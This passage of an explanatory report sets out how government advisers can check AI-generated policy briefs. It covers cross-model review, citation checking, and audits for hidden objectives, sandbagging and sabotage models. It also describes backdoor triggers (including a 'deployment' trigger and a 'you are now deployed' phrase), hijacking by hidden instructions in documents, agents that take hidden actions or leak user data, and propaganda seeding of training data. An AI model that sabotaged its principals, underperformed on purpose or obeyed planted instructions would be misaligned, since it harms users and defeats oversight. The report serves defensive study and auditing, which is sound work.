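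Researchers disagree about when to bring in the second model. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) proposes doing so when the first model's answers vary a moderate amount, which saves money because the user doesn't run the second model on very consistent answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found the second model most useful for those very consistent answers. Among the 5% of answers that looked most certain, other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong ones than with the right ones. An adviser who has time for only one comparison should probably check an important figure that the first model gives every time.

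The method works best when a question has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, which good models agree on. It worked well for translation and poorly for news summaries, because two good summaries can stress different facts. This is a serious limitation in government, where summarising documents is one of the main uses of AI.

### One model reviewing another's draft

Microsoft now sells this kind of check in Researcher, a tool within its Copilot assistant that writes reports from web pages and work files. Microsoft says that in Researcher's Critique mode, a GPT model writes the draft and Claude reviews it before the user sees the result. Claude looks for weak sources, gaps and important claims without a precise citation, then produces an improved version.

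gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, reports results on 100 complex research tasks. Compared with Researcher using a single model, Critique raised the score for factual accuracy by 2.58 points, and the scores for presentation and for breadth and depth by a little over three points each. There was no statistically significant gain on academic questions or on "needle-in-a-haystack" tasks, which involve finding an obscure detail. The take-up rate from a regional insulation pilot is that kind of detail.

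The reports were graded by GPT-5.2, which came from the same developer as the drafting model, so the two may have overlooked the same mistakes. gauravanand says GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three graders considered in the paper that introduced the tasks. The results are averages, so they don't show how often the reviewing model removed an error, missed one or introduced one.

Critique gives the user a finished report, which may hide disagreements between the two models. In another mode, Model Council, GPT and Claude each write a full report, and a third model summarises where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. This is much closer to what an adviser needs than the side-by-side comparison in USAi, although she could easily read only the summary, and the third model may also miss a contradiction. When Microsoft introduced them, both modes were available only through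 an early-access programme, and an organisation's administrator has to allow the use of Anthropic's models.

### Checking claims and citations

Comparing answers can reveal a conflict, but settling it usually requires checking a source. An official or a program can check a brief by splitting it into claims, finding the passage cited for each, and deciding whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. *HalluScan* (2026) and *HEDGE* (2025) describe software that does the last step with language models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

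Suppose the insulation brief says that 12% of landlords took up the grant. If the evaluation says that 12% of eligible landlords applied, the citation is real and the number matches, but the claim is still wrong. Some applicants may have been refused, and many landlords may not have been eligible. A search for "12%" would miss this error, so a reader or a good program has to compare what the two sentences mean.

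Checking claims against their sources can catch errors that two models share, if the source is right and the checker understands it. A claim copied accurately from a poor study or a tampered document will still pass. A language model used as the checker can also misread the source, possibly in the same way as the model that wrote the brief.

To find omissions, an official can reverse the process by listing the evaluation's main findings and looking for each in the brief. This takes longer and works only for documents she knows about.

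Time is the main constraint on these tests, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would change the recommendation. In Helming and Marsh's example, the chatbot keeps repeating that congestion charging cuts peak-hour traffic by 15% to 25%. Alex sends this and other important claims to the department's analysts. Alex later thinks the numbers are probably right but isn't sure they measure the right things, which is a question for the analysts rather than a citation checker.

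### Questions without an answer key

Most of these measurements come from tests on trivia, exams, mathematics and short factual statements. These tasks resemble parts of a policy brief, such as the take-up rate in the pilot, but not the question of whether the government should extend the grant to private landlords.

A brief also differs in form from a benchmark answer, which may be a date or a single letter. It might contain 40 claims in a deliberate order, and an adviser who generates it ten times will get ten versions that select and arrange the evidence differently. She would learn very little from a single uncertainty score for the whole brief. She would do better to test the few figures that matter most, and then compare which options, risks and affected groups each version includes.

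Agreement on the final recommendation isn't evidence that the recommendation is sound. Two models may both recommend the landlord grant because their answers rest on the same assumption, that cutting energy use matters more than limiting public spending. Rewording the prompt can reveal that assumption, but only if the adviser thinks to question it.

Alex wants to show the shortlist of traffic proposals to a group of experts and ask for criticism. Morgan, the fictional manager, decides to ask the experts for their own proposals first, so that the chatbot's list doesn't steer the discussion, and to leave time afterwards for the claims that Alex wants them to challenge.

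## Tests for tampering with models and their sources

Rewording a question or looking up a citation tests only one answer. A model that someone has tampered with may answer thousands of questions properly and mislead the user only on one subject or when a trigger appears. If someone has planted a false report on the web, a citation to it will be genuine and match the claim. Researchers measure how well people can detect such tampering by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether others find it. They also search for material that propagandists have planted and count how often it turns up in answers.

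### Audits for a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a fault, and a second team examines the model without knowing what the fault is. Marks and colleagues introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic. Their model's hidden aim was to get high scores from the automated systems that rate models during training, even where those systems reward bad answers. Three of the four teams that investigated it had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

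A department that rents access to a chatbot is in the fourth team's position. But one game with four teams can't show how much the extra access mattered, and such games are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors who have played once know the answer, and that there are too few experts to recruit new ones each time. It describes AI agents built to carry out the audit instead.

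*AuditBench* (2026) used an agent of this kind to compare auditing tools on 56 models that researchers had given planted behaviours and trained not to disclose them. The most effective tools used another model to write many varied prompts for the model being tested. Tools that look inside the network sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only prompts and replies. This is encouraging for departments without access to a model's weights, though human experts may make better use of the weights than this agent did.

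The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made the audit harder still. The success rate on one set of planted faults may therefore be a poor predictor of the success rate on another.

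Auditors in these games often have help that a government buyer would lack. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the auditing team could compare a model that had the undesired behaviour with one that didn't, and still used hints about where the behaviour appeared. A buyer normally has no clean copy and no hints, and the supplier may update the model a month after the audit.

Anthropic has since tested a short version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. Its researchers trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or answering unhelpfully, and mixed them with two harmless ones. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Jordan and Joseph describe a similar mix of five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The harmless models are necessary because an auditor could otherwise get a perfect score by accusing every model.

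Anthropic's sabotage models generally misbehaved only when the company's own staff were using them, so an auditor who tested such a model with general-knowledge questions could easily conclude that it was sound. A ministry's audit should therefore use the ministry's own system prompt and realistic requests for briefs, including on the subjects where someone would gain most from distorting the advice.

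### Scanning for backdoors

Ordinary safety tests are a poor way to find a backdoor because the testers are unlikely to happen to use the trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger can be as innocuous as the current year in the system prompt. A model with that trigger could pass every test in December and start misbehaving in January.

Microsoft has built a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger without knowing in advance what the trigger is or what it does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

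The scanner did less well when the output varied. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. Manipulated policy advice would also vary. A backdoor that made a model favour one country's suppliers would produce different wording in every brief, with no fixed phrase for a scanner to find. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than many models that governments use.

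A scan can sometimes find roughly what a trigger is about without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeated a hateful sentence whenever a prompt began with the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The scan's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look. An investigator who only tried each phrase and saw a normal reply might wrongly clear the model.

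Other methods look for warning signs inside the model as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in controlled tests, simple detectors of this kind have separated normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. But they must look for the right signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor, a short Latin phrase that made it switch from English to French. Through most of the later layers, detectors trained to recognise languages still classified the text as English, so a defence that watched for signs of French there would have missed the switch.

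*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in AI agents, which are systems that can use tools such as search and email. The backdoor makes the agent take a hidden action while giving the user its usual reply, so checking the brief would not reveal it. To detect it, a department would need to log every action the agent took and have a person or program review the log. *SilentCall* also cites Zhang and Pei (2026), in which agents leaked the user's material through searches that looked ordinary, and two filtering products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop them.

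### What planted faults can show about real ones

An auditing method that misses a planted fault would probably miss a similar real one. Finding the planted fault is weaker evidence that the method works, because real faults may be of a kind nobody thought to plant.

Suppose that one in every 100 models offered to governments has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean scan reduces the chance that a given model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. But if the scanner can't detect half of real backdoors, and it catches 88% of the rest, a clean scan only reduces the chance to about 0.56%. Nobody knows the true share of undetectable backdoors, because nobody has a list of real ones.

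Faults that arise by accident should be easier to find because nobody has hidden them, but they may have no trigger. When there is a trigger, auditors can compare how the model behaves with and without it. If a model leans slightly towards deregulation in all its economic advice, they can find the lean only by comparing the model with something else, such as another model or a panel of experts, and then they have to decide which of the two is biased.

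### How the US government tests Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. One part of the evaluation tested for hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it from its task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

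The gap has since narrowed for at least one Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the current test, in which the model works as an agent with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, one of which contains a hidden attack. CAISI tries 31 publicly known attacks on one set of cases, picks the best for each situation, and measures the success rate on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that keeps adjusting an attack to suit the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) but fewer than the closed US ones. The second result matters more to a ministry, because a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to limit itself to publicly known attacks.

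Both tests measure whether the agent carries out a harmful task. They don't measure how often a hidden instruction would bias a summary of consultation responses towards one side. Such bias is the greater danger for a policy adviser and is harder to score.

CAISI's first evaluation also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the US models. The absolute rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its responses in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

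A later test, on an expanded set of questions, found a much larger difference between languages. Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on state narratives, so it gives no comparable figure.

CAISI could run the Chinese models on its own servers because their weights are public. It warns that the developers' online services might give different results, so a department using one would need a separate test. CAISI depended on the suppliers for the closed US models. To measure their full capabilities, it used versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models that had some safeguards switched off and aren't available to ordinary customers.

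### Separating slant from fair disagreement

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the outcome. When the DeepSeek evaluation was released, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The numbers may still be right, but they depend on what CAISI counted as misleading.

It is useful to score a model's refusals separately from its agreement with a government's position, because an adviser will notice a refusal and look elsewhere but may not notice that an answer repeats a false claim. In a memo described in Reuters' *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, US officials first recorded whether a model engaged with a question, and then how closely its answer matched Beijing's position. A single failure rate that combines the two can mislead. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the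 West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. They explain that the gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

An evaluator can also ask the same question in several languages. The think tank CEPA describes an audit in which Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. A model's account of the facts of an attack shouldn't depend on the language of the question, though people can reasonably disagree about who should make concessions in peace talks.

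However, a difference between a model's answers in two languages doesn't prove that its developer intended it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a study in *Nature* which found that models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A model can therefore pick up a government's slant from ordinary training text, wherever its developer is based.

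Opinions are harder to judge than facts. An evaluator can't mark a model wrong for stating that Taiwan's status is a matter for China alone, as she could for a false casualty figure. She can check whether the answer mentions that others disagree, and whether the model presents Washington's contested positions in the same way. This comparison helps show whether the model is slanted toward Beijing or carelessly states every government's position as fact. CAISI's published summaries report agreement with Chinese positions but don't include a comparison with American ones. Officials applying the US government's rules on unbiased AI will face the same problem with domestic models.

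### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was flooding the web to change what chatbots say, a tactic others call "LLM grooming".

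An academic audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different result in April 2025. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The researchers argued that the cause was mostly "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot searching the web finds only the propaganda. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from very specific questions that closely matched the network's stories. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that identified it as disinformation.

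The two explanations overlap, because a propagandist who invents a story that no newspaper has covered both creates a data void and fills it. The audit acknowledges that people may create such gaps on purpose, and an article in Lawfare argues that some failures are accidental and others result from deliberate seeding. The audit did find, however, that the network had little success on subjects with good coverage.

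Tests in 2026 suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. In October the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. In one example, Russian state media reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral was asked about this eight times. Some of its answers said there was no evidence for the capture and others stated it as fact, so an adviser who asked only once could have got either answer.

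Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers, or roughly 20% of all its answers. Mistral presented it as true in 48%, or roughly 34% of all its answers.

The largest study found far less propaganda. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about propaganda themes agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, sets out three measures: whether an answer makes the Kremlin's argument, whether it gives the Kremlin's view without correction,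 and whether it cites a known propaganda outlet. No model did best on all three. Gemini cited no Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a test by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Another 31% used the organisation's narratives without naming the source.

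| Test | What the questions were about | Share of answers that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | A mix of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered | About 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) |
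| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda themes | Under 10% |

The studies define support differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide for a minister who asks a general question about the war. An intelligence analyst has more reason to worry, because a question about a particular village or a little-known official is much closer to those in GDI's test.

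Tests should also compare chatbots with the usual alternative, a search engine. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false claims to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time, and left a false claim unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. In one answer, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France, and its caveat that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph. A busy adviser might not read that far, or might leave the caveat out of her own summary.

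All these tests measure chatbots' answers, and in many of them the chatbots could search the web, so the tests can't easily show whether propaganda has entered the models' training. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as training data. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda articles by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The researchers also gave an older Meta model the first sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word.

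DFRLab concludes that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models, which seems more confident than its results justify. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, and the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them in the same test. They could not test most Pravda articles, which are too recent for that model to have seen. Developers filter what they take from the archive, and those who filter least are probably most at risk.

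There is good evidence that Russian organisations want this to work. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), they describe plans for Wikipedia-style sites about Armenian politicians and some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before the hosting company blocked them. The documents show what the company intended, but a contractor seeking funding has good reason to exaggerate what it can achieve.

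### Hidden instructions in submissions and tenders

Unlike planted articles, which give a model false information, hidden instructions are meant to change how it uses the information it has. Anyone who can send a document to a ministry can include them, such as a bidder for a contract or a landlords' association that adds them in white text to its consultation response.

An official can look for white text by extracting everything the software reads from the file and comparing it with the printed page. This won't expose an instruction in plain sight, such as one in a footnote on page 180. To check for one, she can run the summary again without the suspect document. Suppose 40 organisations responded and the AI summary says that most tenants' groups support the grant. If it says that most oppose the grant once the landlords' response is removed, something in that response has affected how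 the model summarised the others. Because summaries vary from run to run anyway, she should run the summary several times with the document and several times without it.

Separating data from commands is the most promising defence. The simplest version labels the document as material to summarise and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside it. This offers limited protection because the model has no built-in barrier between data and commands. A stronger version limits the damage a hidden instruction can do. The department could have a model read each response separately, with no access to email or other files, and fill in a form with the organisation's position, its main reason and a page number. Ordinary software would then count the forms. A hidden instruction in the landlords' response could falsify their own entry but not the other 39.

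Filtering removes suspicious text or sources before the model reads them, but determined opponents can often get round it. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Yet 13 answers agreed with the claim when Claude had the list, compared with 10 when it did not. That difference is too small to be meaningful, and it gives no sign that blocking the sites made the answers more accurate. The same claims may have reached the model through sites that were not on the list.

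Provenance records let officials find every brief that used a source later found to have been tampered with. For each brief, the department would keep the files and web pages the system read, a note of who supplied them and when, and a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The record has to include sources the answer doesn't cite. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so GDI's researchers had to work out from the wording of the answers which sources Claude had used. A provenance record can't show that a source is right, because an authentic, unaltered press release from the Russian defence ministry may still be false.

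### True facts, selectively arranged

A manipulator may be able to mislead AI agents with true statements alone, without hidden instructions. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether true fragments in a suitable order could lead AI agents to a conclusion that none of the fragments supported. They took 1,090 rumours from Twitter discussions of six news events, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. An AI system selected true fragments related to each rumour, arranged them as a series of posts and checked them against the original records. The posts never stated the rumour as an established fact.

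In one case, the posts said the police officer Ahmed Merabet was present when the *Charlie Hebdo* attack began, and later said he had died. The agents concluded that he was the first victim, which neither fact establishes. Of the 14 models, 12 accepted more than 65% of all the rumours, often with high confidence.

Source checking would have passed every post, because each was true. The error was in the connection between them, which had no citation to check. A brief on the insulation grant could mislead in the same way. It might say that the government extended the grant in March, complaints about damp rose in May, and the regulator suspended an installer in June. Each statement could have a sound source, and the minister might still wrongly conclude that the grant was causing damp.

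Having more models check the posts did little to help. Hu and colleagues had five agents read the same posts separately and vote, and they still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model then reviewed the posts and the five agents' reasoning, and accepted 58% to 70%. The five agents had all read the same selection of facts, so their agreement added almost no evidence. Asking two small models to reason step by step made them more likely to accept the rumours.

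The high acceptance rates need careful interpretation. The study defines a rumour as a claim that was unconfirmed when it circulated, and some rumours are true. In the 2014 Ottawa shooting case, the fragments included reports that the suspect had converted to Islam, and the agents accepted that he was a convert. That is a much smaller leap than the one about Merabet. The researchers also tuned their method to produce this effect. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 27% for a single AI system with one prompt.

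Hu and colleagues first looked for a warning sign in how strongly each post influenced the models. This failed because good evidence also changes a reader's mind and produced much the same pattern. They then built a monitor that checks whether each post would establish the claim if accurate or merely makes the claim plausible. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts push the claim strongly but none establishes it.

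The monitor raised the alarm for 91% of the misleading series and 4% of ordinary chronological reports about the same events. When the researchers passed its assessment to four models, the accuracy of the models' decisions rose by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. But the ordinary reports made for an easy comparison because they did not promote any claim. Hu and colleagues also used their method to arrange posts around claims that were not rumours, and the monitor found direct support in only 39% of those series. It could therefore raise the alarm over many sound conclusions, particularly those that need two posts to establish.

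An adviser can do something similar by hand. In the draft on the insulation grant, she would mark each stated or implied claim that one thing caused another, and ask which source establishes the link. For the damp complaints, that source would need to compare homes that had the work done with similar homes that did not.

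## Experiments on how people use AI advice and second opinions

A check on AI advice is useful only if it leads the reader to a better decision. To test this, researchers give people a mix of right and wrong advice and record how they use it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that such tests have to count both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. A person who rejects every suggestion avoids all the wrong advice but also loses all the right advice.

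Which error matters more depends partly on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose an adviser reads 100 AI-drafted briefs, ten of them faulty. She accepts six of the faulty ones and rejects five of the sound ones, for a total of 11 mistakes. A new procedure makes her more suspicious, so she accepts only three faulty briefs but rejects 14 sound ones, for a total of 17. The procedure is still worthwhile if acting on a faulty brief does more than three times as much harm as discarding a sound one.

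### Officials, caseworkers and cadets

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert in any of the experiments. This is a narrow test of automation bias, because it would not detect people who trusted both sources too much.

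In the second experiment, members of the public followed the prediction more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whoever had made it, but the civil servants did not. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), another study of frontline officials, found that they trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Officials with this habit would check the advice they disliked and accept the rest without checking, much as West Midlands Police accepted the invented football match.

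*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect among 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles, recruited from non-profit organisations that help clients apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. A control group worked unaided, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

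The unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. Chatbots that were at least 96% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. So on at least a fifth of the questions, caseworkers were shown a correct suggestion but chose another answer. Under-reliance was worst on the hardest questions, where caseworkers scored 22% without help and only 65% with a perfect chatbot.

Over-reliance was most damaging on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. Yet chatbots that were only 53% to 73% accurate still raised average scores by 8 points, because they were more accurate than the caseworkers were alone. A department that looked only at the average could adopt such a tool without noticing that it led staff to give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly themselves.

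Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment tested how well they could judge a suggestion from what they already knew, not how well they could check it. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, reasonably arguing that caseworkers also have other demands on their attention at work.

Future army officers did somewhat better than civilians in an experiment on identifying aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough detail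 to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of those rounds, and civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in about 8% of their answers and civilians in about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Military education may explain the gap, but the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

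Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates under-reliance. Their design should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice among the cadets, and they analysed 516, so they seem to have kept nearly all the trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who chose correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

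The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made little difference to civilians. In this experiment it had no connection with whether the advice was right, although considering a system's test record is sensible. An official who has only a supplier's assurance that a system was tested can't tell whether that assurance is connected with the accuracy of its advice.

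Most of the evidence on judges concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend if released before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and other studies in which they often overrode it. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the judges were right to do so. In one study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little about their later conduct.

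### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people who use an assistant every day learn how far to trust it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then received advice on five of them, usually in a conversation of up to five minutes, and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

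When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. The researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive in that case. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

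An adviser who puts an AI forecast of take-up into the insulation brief may wait two years to find out whether it was right, and may have changed jobs by then. From using the assistant every day, she learns how well it writes but very little about how accurate it is. A department could give staff faster feedback by having them use the assistant on old policy questions with known outcomes, then showing them the results.

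Participants gave in more often after a discussion with the AI than after only being told its answer. They also trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65% in the experiment that compared them). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants. However, Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people find hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, while random guessing would have given 50%. Officials may hold on to a correct answer more firmly in a field they know.

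An assistant can also make people less likely to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline any question. They chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first of five experiments, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%.

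The third experiment also measured confidence. Access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with AI consulted it a little less and got 17% right, but they still declined to answer only 2% of the questions. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without participants asking for it, as it does above many search results. With no money at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of the questions, while those who saw no advice declined 35%.

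Participants had little reason to be careful, with only ten cents at stake on film trivia. The same behaviour would be harmful in a ministry, where "we don't know how many landlords would apply" may be the most useful thing an official can tell a minister. An assistant that supplies a plausible number makes officials less likely to admit in the brief that they don't know.

### Why explanations can make a wrong answer harder to reject

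An obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Most participants could not have solved the problems themselves. Each of the five groups of 25 saw something different alongside the question. The rates for the two kinds of error below are calculated from the paper's published accuracy figures.

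| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | All judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 53% | 39% | 54% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 55% | 24% | 60% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 52% | 35% | 56% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 58% | 25% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 47% | 32% | 60% |

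People who saw an argument for the answer accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw the answer alone. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. But each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so the fall in the share accepted, from 53% with the answer alone to 47% with arguments on both sides, could easily be due to chance. Even the gap between 58% with a one-sided argument and 47% with arguments on both sides is uncertain.

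Palod and colleagues say that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure the group with no explanation did worst, at 47%, because its members could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. A firmer conclusion is that one-sided explanations mainly persuade people. An earlier experiment by Bansal and others, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites, also found that explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike, and that people did no better with them than when they saw only the answer and the AI's confidence.

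This happens because a language model can write a convincing case for almost anything. Suppose 80% of its answers are right, and it gives a convincing explanation for 90% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. A reader who finds the explanation convincing should raise her estimate that the answer is right only from 80% to about 81%. Most people raise it by much more. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that models present invented material in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that users can mistake polished writing for reliable information.

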